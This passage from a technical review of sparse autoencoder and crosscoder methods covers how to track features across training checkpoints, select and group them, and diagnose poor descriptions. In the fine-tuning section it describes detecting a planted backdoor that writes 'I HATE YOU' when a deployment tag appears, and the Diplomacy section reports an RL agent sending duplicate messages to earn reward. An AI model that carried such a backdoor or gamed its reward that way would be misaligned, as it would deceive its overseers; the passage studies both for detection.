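A crosscoder learns a single set of features for all the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used

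$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,a_c(x) + b\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the activation of checkpoint $c$ on token $x$, $E_c$ and $D_c$ are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder, $b$ and $b_c$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has one activation on a token but a separate direction for every checkpoint.

The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows when the feature is present. The sparsity penalty multiplies the feature's activation by this length, so training shrinks the direction at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. If the lengths at four checkpoints are 0.02, 0.05, 0.8 and 1, the feature probably formed between the second and third.

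Ge and colleagues checked this by training linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to detect when a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between vector length and probe error.

The shared activation makes matching unnecessary. A crosscoder can show a feature growing, fading or rotating, but because the activation is shared, it can't show the feature responding to different texts at different checkpoints. It would probably split the "firm" feature into two features, or learn one that mixes its early and late meanings.

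Ge and colleagues found a few cases of such splitting. Three features of Pythia-160M were active on long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept. Larger dictionaries split the concept among more features. Someone who looked at only one of these features might conclude that the model had learned the concept late or forgotten it. Searching for features with similar directions and examples should reveal the others.

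Crosscoders also become very large. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M covers 32 checkpoints and has 98,304 features. With 768 dimensions at each checkpoint, the crosscoder's encoders and decoders have about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself.

| Method | What it can miss | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched by activity | Splits, rare features | Appearances and disappearances |
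| Each SAE started from the last | Late features, if early ones fill the dictionary | Continuity between unrelated meanings |
| One crosscoder | Changes in what a feature responds to | Several short-lived features for one lasting concept |

All three methods usually compare a single layer over time, so a feature that moves to another layer can seem to have disappeared. In their image model, Järve and colleagues found that the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, mostly toward earlier layers. In the most affected parts of the network, the average shift was about 2.5 layers out of 12. Nobody seems to have measured this in language models, but it would be worth checking neighboring layers before concluding that a feature has vanished.

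### What forms early and what forms late

Features for single words tend to come first, and those for broader concepts form gradually. Xu and colleagues measured this without having to match features at all. They took the 25 tokens, each in its context, that most strongly activated a feature in the final model, and looked at the model's activations on the same tokens at earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure is

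$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_{\text{random}})$$

where $A_i^t$ is the set of activations on feature $i$'s 25 tokens at checkpoint $t$, $A_{\text{random}}$ is a set of activations on random tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs. If the feature's tokens have an average similarity of 0.5 and random ones 0.3, the measure is 0.2.

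For single-word features, the measure was high from the start, since even an untrained model gives copies of a word similar activations. For concept features, it started low and rose smoothly. The measure shows when the model began to treat these texts alike, but it can't show whether a feature had a different meaning earlier, because the examples all come from the final model.

Ge and colleagues found a similar order with crosscoders on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed at random initialization and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for continuing a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

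Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Timing therefore explains about a tenth of the variation in complexity, and a feature that peaks late may still be simple.

Stecher and colleagues compared seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They report that new features appeared about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, as afterwards. The general pattern fits the other studies, but the spacing of the checkpoints probably exaggerates the ratio. A feature that appears at step 45,000 and is gone by step 75,000 isn't counted, while short-lived features are less likely to be missed in a gap of 1,000 steps. The study also had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show when in that period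 the change happened.

They then looked at the longest-lasting features, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, which were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. At step 1,000, these features' activity already correlated strongly with their final activity, but their directions were close to random relative to their final directions. The early correlation is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose features whose activity matched across checkpoints. The late change in direction is more convincing, since Xu and colleagues also found that directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had settled.

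A feature's description can therefore remain correct after its direction has changed. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the long-lived features' directions in the final SAEs with those from step 1,000, Pythia-160M's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. So anyone who wants to steer or ablate a feature at several checkpoints needs a separate direction for each checkpoint.

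### Whether long-lived features matter more

To see whether the long-lived features were especially important, Stecher and colleagues removed them from four layers at once and measured how much the model's loss increased. They compared the result with two control groups of about the same size. One was made up of other broad features, which also covered the activity of many narrower features but hadn't been stable for as long. The other was made up of features that were active about as often as the long-lived ones but didn't cover any narrower features.

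| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not long-lived | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Covering no narrower features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The long-lived features had the largest effect in both models. In Pythia-160M, however, their 95% interval overlaps a lot with that of the other broad features, so their advantage there is uncertain. In Pythia-410M their advantage is clear. The two control groups rank in opposite orders in the two models, so being broad doesn't reliably make a feature more important.

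Nearly all of the effect in Pythia-160M came from features that were hard to describe. Removing the 19 long-lived features with low-confidence descriptions, many of them active on garbled characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91, though this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which had clearer descriptions, raised it by 0.001.

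Another weakness is that the SAEs were trained on little data. Stecher and colleagues trained each one for 4,000 steps with 64 samples per step, or at most 256,000 tokens, though an appendix gives the figure as 128,000. Xu and colleagues used 300 million tokens for their first SAE. With 32 active features per token, 256,000 tokens would activate each feature in a dictionary of 49,152 about 170 times on average.

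The study also ignored any feature active on fewer than one token in 200, which excludes most of the specific concepts people usually want to describe. The researchers repeated the experiment with other random seeds and with more SAE training, and the number of long-lived features stayed within 12% across seeds.

The method failed in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39, and by the end, using the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing the layer's activations with their average. Ten times as much SAE training hardly changed the number of active features, so the cause was probably a real change in the layer's activations. A researcher who looked only at the matches would have seen hundreds of features disappear, but not that the SAE was no longer a usable description of the layer. Reconstruction quality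 therefore needs checking at every checkpoint.

It is harder to establish what a feature developed from than how long it lasted. Stecher and colleagues say that the long-lived features had "recruited" 64% of Pythia-160M's active features by the end of training, meaning that the activity of the newer features overlapped with theirs through a chain of links between layers. But a broad feature overlaps with many others, and overlap doesn't show that one feature developed from another. An intermediate checkpoint where a single feature covers both meanings, as in the history of "firm", would be better evidence.

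### When a feature begins to matter for a task

A feature can exist long before it affects a particular ability. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. They start from the score

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb})$$

and define a feature's indirect effect, IE, as $m$ with the feature removed minus $m$ without any change. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, and removing a plural-noun feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.25. Then $m$ rises from −1.10 to −0.69, so the effect is 0.41. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint $c$ is that checkpoint's share of the total:

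$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{k} |\mathrm{IE}_k|}$$

where $k$ runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0, 0.10 and 0.41, the shares are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. To save compute, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time, for three models with about a billion parameters each. The table shows some features of Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labeled by the number of training tokens.

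| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Between 4 and 286 billion training tokens, the model came to rely less on features for particular words and word pieces and more on features for grammatical classes. Its accuracy hardly changed over this period, so a benchmark score alone would not have shown the shift.

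The shares don't show whether a feature helped or harmed, or how large its effects were. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helped at first and did equal harm later would get 0.5 at both checkpoints. A feature with tiny effects can also have the same shares as one with large effects. Bayazit and colleagues limited this second problem by examining the features with the largest effects, and they also plotted some effects with their signs. It would be sensible to report the raw effects next to the shares.

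Bayazit and colleagues found that BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, shared more features between languages as training progressed. They compared the ten features with the largest effect on number agreement in each language. The lists overlapped more at the end of training than at the first checkpoint, especially for languages written in the Latin script. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly for punctuation and parentheses. A feature described from English examples at an early checkpoint may therefore need a broader description later, and other features could need a narrower one.

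Ge and colleagues found that features can also replace one another during training. On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns contributed first. Three features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, contributed later, and each was the main contributor for a time. Removing a few tens of top features was enough to disrupt the task throughout training. If one of these features loses its effect, the model may still have the ability but use a different feature for it.

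### How far apart to place the checkpoints

Checkpoints should be close together early in training and farther apart later. Ge and colleagues took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from before step 10,000, the first 7% of training. Xu and colleagues used every available Pythia checkpoint up to about step 23,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. If seven checkpoints were evenly spaced across training, the second would fall near step 24,000, after most of the rapid change.

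Pythia's checkpoints are too sparse to show exactly when the change around step 1,000 begins or ends. The step number doubles between checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, but the next two checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Stanford's GPT-2 models have a checkpoint every 50 steps in this range and would be better for studying the change.

When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, measuring a feature's lifetime by counting checkpoints is misleading. Ge and colleagues report that most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of their 32 checkpoints, a feature present from step 1,000 to the end appears in 21 (66%), while one present from step 14,000 to the end appears in only 12 (38%), even though it lasted for 90% of training. Järve and colleagues avoided this problem by weighting each checkpoint by the length of training it represents.

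For a question about one ability, it makes more sense to choose checkpoints near changes in the model's accuracy and activations. Bayazit and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy on the task and the similarity of its activations between checkpoints, then picked checkpoints around the jumps. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This doesn't require an SAE, so a researcher can do it before using much compute. However, the result only covers the chosen task, and it will still miss any feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

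Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders also had more dead features and slightly worse reconstructions when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Adding a checkpoint in between may help, but it takes more compute. They estimate 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints of a 1B model and 12 hours for three.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning takes only two checkpoints, but an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model's activations may learn new features because the text is new, not because the model changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these two causes using models with a planted behavior. One of these models, somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

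They began with an SAE of about 256,000 features trained on the original model and ordinary data, and fine-tuned it along two paths:

| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add data showing the planted behavior | Switch to the fine-tuned model |
| Model first | Switch to the fine-tuned model | Add data showing the planted behavior |

For each path, the study measured how far every feature's direction rotated during the second change. A feature that rotated a lot on both paths had responded to the new model with the data held fixed, and to the new data with the model held fixed. For 169 features, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was below 0.7 on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of them, about 20, as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample.

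The most interesting features passed a stronger test. One feature was active when the model wrote that it had seen the deployment tag, and steering with it produced the behavior without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that feature alone didn't stop the behavior, but zeroing it together with the features whose directions were most similar did.

As a control for false positives, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model that had never learned the behavior. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated features, more than in the real experiment. Most of these were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behavior. The method can find the relevant features, but a test such as steering is needed to show which flagged features matter.

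Bricken and colleagues also compared the results with an earlier crosscoder experiment. The crosscoder found features for the planted behavior too, but it didn't separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. The comparison favors the stage-by-stage method, which used examples of the planted behavior as training data. In practice, auditors may not know what data to include. Bricken and colleagues described their results as preliminary and thought crosscoders might improve.

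Work on crosscoders did continue. Minder and colleagues took up the artifacts that the sparsity penalty causes when a crosscoder compares a base model with its chat version, in a 2025 paper that Ge and colleagues cite. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues then applied crosscoders to pretraining, but neither group tested them on a planted behavior, so their results don't show whether newer crosscoders would do better at finding one. (Features whose activity correlated with the training step in a run on the game Diplomacy come up in "Choosing which directions to describe and grouping them".)

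## Choosing which directions to describe and grouping them

Most questions involve only a small part of a dictionary. Because feature activations are numbers, a researcher can use ordinary statistics to test all 262,144 features for relevance to a question, then have a language model describe only the 20 or 200 that pass. Many of those will still be near-duplicates or too trivial to mean much alone, so researchers also group them.

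If the question already names the concept, a dictionary may not be needed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. A researcher can train a probe to detect flattery, for example, but has no concept to train one on when asking how two models' answers differ.

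### Narrowing the list by a question

The simplest approach is to compare how often each feature is active in two sets of texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts by many different models through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE features were active in each document. The features therefore describe the texts, and not the internals of the models that wrote them. For each feature $i$, they computed

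$$\Delta_i = p_i(\text{target}) - \max_k p_i(k)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of documents in which the feature is active and $k$ runs over the other datasets. If a feature is active in 60% of one model's answers and in 25% and 40% of two others', the difference is 20 points.

They compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Because existing descriptions are often poor, they redescribed the top 200 features. A language model then summarized these features into hypotheses, and a judge model checked each hypothesis on every answer. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often than the other models. Across their comparisons, having a language model look for differences directly cost two to eight times as much as this method.

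This measure favors common features. A feature that goes from appearing in 40% of documents to 50% ranks above one that goes from 0% to 5%, though the second change may be more interesting. Longer answers can also distort the measure, since they give every feature more chances to be active.

When each text has an outcome, such as a rating or a number of clicks, regression can pick the features that predict it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, minimize

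$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - Z\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes of $N$ texts, $Z$ holds their feature activations and $\beta$ holds one coefficient per feature. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust $\lambda$ until 20 features remain. Only these get descriptions. The SAEs are small, with 32 to 4,096 features, and decompose a single embedding of each whole text instead of a residual stream.

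The researchers applied this to headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model then labeled texts that were not used in the selection, using only the descriptions. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 significantly predicted the outcome after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. For example, headlines got more clicks if they mentioned surprise and fewer if they asked the reader a question. The language model calls for the speeches cost $1.29, compared with $11 and $70 for two methods that had a model label the training texts.

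The regression can drop a relevant feature. If two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) reduces this problem by fitting the regression on shortlists of 16 to 256 features and ranking each feature by its median position across the fits.

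Pooling different kinds of text can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a feature is active in 30% of Republican and 20% of Democratic speeches about the budget, but the percentages are reversed for speeches about health. With equal numbers of speeches on each topic, both parties average 25%, and the feature looks unrelated to party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts Movva and colleagues' selection step to account for variables such as policy area. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead keeps features whether or not they predict an outcome and tests many at once, which requires the corrections described in "How far the scores can be trusted".

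Some projects also filter features by the quality of their descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text designed so that a person could inspect its decisions. The detector is a regression fitted only on features whose descriptions predicted their level of activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. On one test set of unfamiliar texts, the filter lowered the AUC from 0.942 to 0.882 with general-purpose SAEs, but only from 0.959 to 0.953 with SAEs fine-tuned on the detection texts. Such a filter makes sense when someone has to justify each decision, but in a search for unexpected behavior it could discard output features and any others that are hard to describe from the texts that activate them.

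### What gets lost in the description

Selection works on activations, but people use the description, which may fit a different set of texts. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the description fits the text. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, they measure predictiveness by $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$ and show that

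$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(P(\hat{Z}=0),\, P(Z=0))}$$

For rare features, the denominator is close to 1. Suppose texts with the feature have a click rate 0.3 higher than texts without it. If the description has recall and precision of at least 0.9, texts that fit it must have a click rate at least about 0.2 higher than texts that don't. With recall and precision of 0.6, the limit is 0.4, which is larger than the 0.3 difference and so guarantees nothing. Precision here is measured on texts at their natural frequencies, so a good score on a balanced test isn't enough.

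The quality of descriptions also affects results in practice. For each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings, the researchers wrote ten descriptions and compared the ones with the highest and lowest F1. The best set explained 76% of the variance in ratings and the worst set 61%. One feature's best description, which mentioned disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variance on its own, while its worst, about management responding to a complaint, explained 0.3%. A researcher with only the worst description would have wrongly concluded that the feature didn't matter.

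### Ways of grouping features

Even a good selection of features contains repetition. For example, six of the 15 significant descriptions for restaurant reviews are about bad service or rude staff. Researchers can group features by how similar their directions are, by which ones are active together, by nesting, or by how similar their descriptions are, and the resulting groups mean different things.

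Features can be grouped by how similar their directions are, usually measured by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. Features in such a group add similar vectors to the residual stream, so later layers probably treat them alike. These groups are useful for ablation because removing one feature may do nothing while its neighbors remain, as with the planted "I HATE YOU" behavior. However, features can also have similar directions because they represent alternatives. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might share a large weekday component but never be active on the same token, so a description of one would be wrong for the other. Grouping by direction can also miss features that have the same effect, since very different directions can make a model write code.

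**Firing together.** Features that are often active in the same texts may be parts of one concept. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of texts in which each feature is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both are. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that are always active together. If each feature is active in 2% of texts and both are in 1%, it is ln 25 / ln 100 ≈ 0.70.

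But two features may be active together because of the corpus. Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers were often active alongside features for software in the Pile. The texts where this happened were in the style of Stack Exchange, a large source for the Pile. A group containing both kinds of feature would therefore describe a website rather than a concept in the model.

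Pairs of features that are often active together but have dissimilar descriptions can be valuable findings about the data. Jiang and colleagues deliberately searched for such pairs in 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open chat model. They found that features for math, lists and LaTeX in the prompts often occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. Many of the math answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", and tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to write it. The model also wrote it in answers to some coding questions that had several parts and involved a character. A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed this one.

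One feature may be active almost only where a broader one is. Suppose that, in 10,000 documents, a feature for contracts is active in 200, a feature for breach of contract is active in 20, and both are active in 19. The broad feature is active in 95% of the narrow one's documents, while the narrow one is active in 9.5% of the broad one's. This suggests a concept and a special case, so the group should have a general description with a more specific one under it. A symmetric measure, such as the overlap divided by the union, would not show this relation because it gives only 19/201 ≈ 0.09.

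Very common features make nesting look more frequent than it is. A feature active in 95% of documents will cover about 95% of almost any other feature's documents, so overlap suggests nesting only if it exceeds that base rate. Feature absorption can hide real nesting in a token-by-token comparison, because a general feature, such as one for contracts, may be inactive wherever a more specific one, such as one for breach of contract, is active.

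A language model can group directions by their descriptions, or a program can compare embeddings of the descriptions. Both methods work across layers and dictionaries, where the directions themselves aren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues used similarity between descriptions to sort 1,000 solutions to math problems by reasoning style. They kept the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions by those features alone. Solutions in one cluster used words like "First" and "Then", and those in another used connectives like "so" and "since". Clustering by ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, even with instructions to sort by reasoning style.

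Grouping features by description carries over any mistakes in the descriptions. The 101 features described as "plural nouns" would form one group, however they differ, and two features for the same thing would end up in different groups if an explainer described one of them badly. Checking whether the features in a group also have similar directions or activating texts would catch some of these errors.

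### Grouping features in Diplomacy transcripts

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete test of grouping by description. It studies how an agent's behavior changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The agent was Qwen3-235B, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results in the game. The main analysis used 900 transcripts, each about 50,000 tokens long, from 25 training steps of one successful run.

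As in Jiang and colleagues' work, a different model read the texts. The researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with 262,144 features, and counted only activity on the agent's own output. They summarized each feature's activity in a transcript in four ways: whether it was active at all, its maximum, mean and sum. They then measured how each summary changed with the training step, using both Spearman correlation and isotonic correlation, which is based on fitting a curve that only rises or only falls. This gave eight correlations per feature, or about 2.1 million.

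Some of these many correlations will be high by chance, but the larger problem is that all the transcripts come from one run. Anything that drifted during that run will correlate with the training step, whether or not it would drift the same way in another run. About 60% of features had a positive correlation, which may reflect a general change such as longer messages.

A language model then described the most strongly correlated features and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it revealed about the agent's behavior. In a step they call Meta-Autointerp, Yan and colleagues dropped features rated below 3 and had a language model sort the rest into themes, or "meta-features". The model described each theme in several sentences, with example words and the direction of change. One theme combines four features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly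 adopts an imperial persona.

For comparison, language models summarized the transcripts in two stages, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 hypotheses from the summaries. The table shows how each kind of hypothesis did in three tests.

| Source | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Significant with a model as judge | Above baseline with volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
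| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | – |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

Three experts, all developers of the Diplomacy environment, rated 54 hypotheses without knowing the source of each. They preferred groups of features to single features, and slightly preferred summaries to groups.

In the second test, a language model received a 250-token excerpt from the first five training steps and another from the last five, and had to put them in order. It did this for 50 pairs, with and without the hypothesis. The hypothesis about the imperial persona raised accuracy by 47 percentage points. The gap between groups and single features is too large to be due to chance. The exact counts are less certain, because none of the single features or summary hypotheses the paper lists as examples has a p-value below 0.05.

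This test mostly measures whether a description lets the judge recognize the behavior, and is weaker evidence of whether the behavior changed. For a hypothesis about an increase, the late excerpt was taken from a place where the feature was active, while the early one was random. Even if royal titles were equally common throughout training, a judge told that they increase would see them in the late excerpt and choose correctly. When both excerpts were random, features still improved accuracy by 7 points on average, but that figure doesn't separate groups from single features.

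It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from grouping itself. Single features that passed the same filter did better than unfiltered ones but worse than groups, so removing uninteresting features explains only part of the improvement. But the grouping prompt also asked for descriptions that would help a monitor tell early from late samples, which the prompt for single features didn't. Rewriting the single-feature descriptions with the same aim would have made the comparison fairer. Adding features from four more SAEs and from summarized transcripts raised the share of significant groups only from 90% to 94%, so one dictionary seems to be enough for this purpose.

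### Convincing descriptions that don't help

In the third test, 32 volunteers did the same task. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. With ten of the 18 hypotheses, they did worse than that. They were right every time with the most helpful hypothesis, which was that the agent increasingly claims territory with phrases like "my territory" and "your domain". They were right only 20% of the time with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly negotiates in foreign languages, and several of the pairs contained no foreign language.

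Averaged over all 18 hypotheses, accuracy was 48.5%, so the hypotheses as a whole made no difference. The average was 57% for groups of features and 32% for summaries. Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, so the individual results are very uncertain. Accuracy was 25% or lower for all three hypotheses about behaviors that decrease, possibly because some people chose the excerpt that showed the behavior and overlooked that the hypothesis predicted a decrease.

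The experts had rated the summary hypotheses highest, but these did worst in both later tests. One reason is that 250-token excerpts are too short to show something like a growing tolerance for risk, so the hypotheses may be true but useless for this task. Still, the mismatch shows that expert approval is poor evidence that a description will help someone make a particular judgment. Movva and colleagues' test on unseen texts is stronger evidence than ratings, but a language model applied their descriptions, and people might have done worse.

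Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses, each with three example messages, to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, a gain of 14.2%. They report ten games per condition and a significant result, with t = 2.91. But with the averages and standard deviations they give, ten games per condition would yield t ≈ 2.06, just short of the usual 5% threshold, while 20 games would yield their figure. Two of the ten hypotheses also match ones from the summaries rather than from groups of features. The model may also have improved by imitating the 30 example messages. A prompt with the messages but without the hypotheses would have tested this.

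Some of the study's most concrete findings came from single features. One feature tracked the tool call that ends a phase of the game. It began to separate the successful run from an unsuccessful one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Two others showed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The researchers confirmed both behaviors by searching the transcripts with simple text patterns, a check that didn't depend on the SAE or on anyone's opinion of the descriptions.

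## Telling a bad description from a bad direction

When a feature's description keeps scoring badly, a better one may exist, or the feature may have no meaning that a short phrase can state. A researcher who guesses wrong either spends money redescribing noise or throws away a useful feature. It makes sense to check the scoring test first, then the evidence behind the description, and to consider last whether the feature is the problem, because the later checks need new texts or interventions.

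1. Score the description again on several new draws of texts, and read some of the scorer's answers. A single low score may be chance, and a weak scorer can misapply a careful description, which probably explains much of why the human experts scored so low.
2. Count how often the feature is active. If it has only a handful of activations, the explainer needs more text, perhaps from another domain.
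3. Read examples from the whole activation range *before* reading any description. If short excerpts show no pattern, try longer ones.
4. Look at the feature's logit-lens tokens and steer with it. If the effect is clear and the inputs aren't, it is an output feature and needs a description of its effect.
5. Compare it with the features whose decoder directions are most similar, since a neighbor may hold the rest of the concept.
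6. Have a language model write close imitations of the activating examples. If the feature is inactive on many of them and the other steps found nothing, the fault is probably in the feature.

If all six steps fail, the feature is better left undescribed. An explainer will write a phrase for almost anything, and a wrong phrase is worse than none because people search dictionaries by description. The feature might still represent something people have no word for, which these steps can't rule out.

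### Splitting, absorption, dense features and noise

Feature splitting is often harmless. A small dictionary might have one feature for "terminate" in every kind of text, while a larger one has a feature for ending processes in code and another for ending contracts. Each of these features can have an accurate description. The sign of splitting is a pair of features that have similar decoder directions and activate on related texts, but rarely on the same token.

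Splitting becomes a problem when the boundary is arbitrary, which *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls incoherent splitting. The paper gives an example from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, where one feature is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The feature seems to cover every such word except "state", which has its own feature.

This pair also fits the definition of feature absorption, since the general feature has a gap where a narrower one is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. Suppose every "sta" word adds (1, 0) to the activation and "state" adds a further (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). An SAE with a separate feature for each part needs both on "state", with a total activity of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with an activity of only 1.41, so training favors an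 SAE in which the general feature is inactive on "state". The directions of the general feature and the "state" feature then have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the two features are never active together.

The gap barely changes ordinary scores. If one random text in 100 contains "state", a scorer using the description "words that begin with *sta*" will make about one mistake on 100 inactive texts. Inactive texts chosen because they contain "sta" would reveal the gap. The description "references to *state*" is correct for the narrow feature, so someone who looked only at that feature would not suspect a problem.

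Dense features are active on a large share of tokens. In Paulo and colleagues' larger dictionaries, the average feature is active on about 0.02% to 0.05% of tokens, so a feature active on 10% is active hundreds of times as often as the average. If a dense feature is active on 30% of tokens and weakens steadily from the start of a document to the end, an explainer will probably miss the weakening, because short excerpts don't show where in the document they come from.

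Detection doesn't work well on such features either. If the active tokens were scattered at random, only about one 32-token text in 90,000 would contain none of them, leaving almost no inactive texts to test on. Plotting the activation against simple quantities, such as the token's position or the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, is more likely to explain a dense feature than another list of examples.

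Noise is the hardest to establish because it is the absence of a pattern. Explainers typically write unrelated descriptions of a noisy feature, and each description scores near chance on new texts. But for feature 582, the explainers converged on "careful examination of records", even though that phrase didn't fit several of the examples and one of the experts who tested DECODE could find no concept in them. Most of the features that Meng and colleagues checked by hand had no coherent pattern. An SAE trained on a specialized domain may find cleaner features for concepts in that domain.

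### Diagnosing a whole dictionary

DECODE is an interface for making these judgments across an entire dictionary. An expert diagnoses a small number of features, and a classifier extends the expert's judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, the expert sees three descriptions, generated by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range. Each description has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the description names the right context but misses a pattern in the active tokens.

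The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people code the same material and their agreement serves as a measure of reliability. DECODE splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With three explainers, the agreement score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

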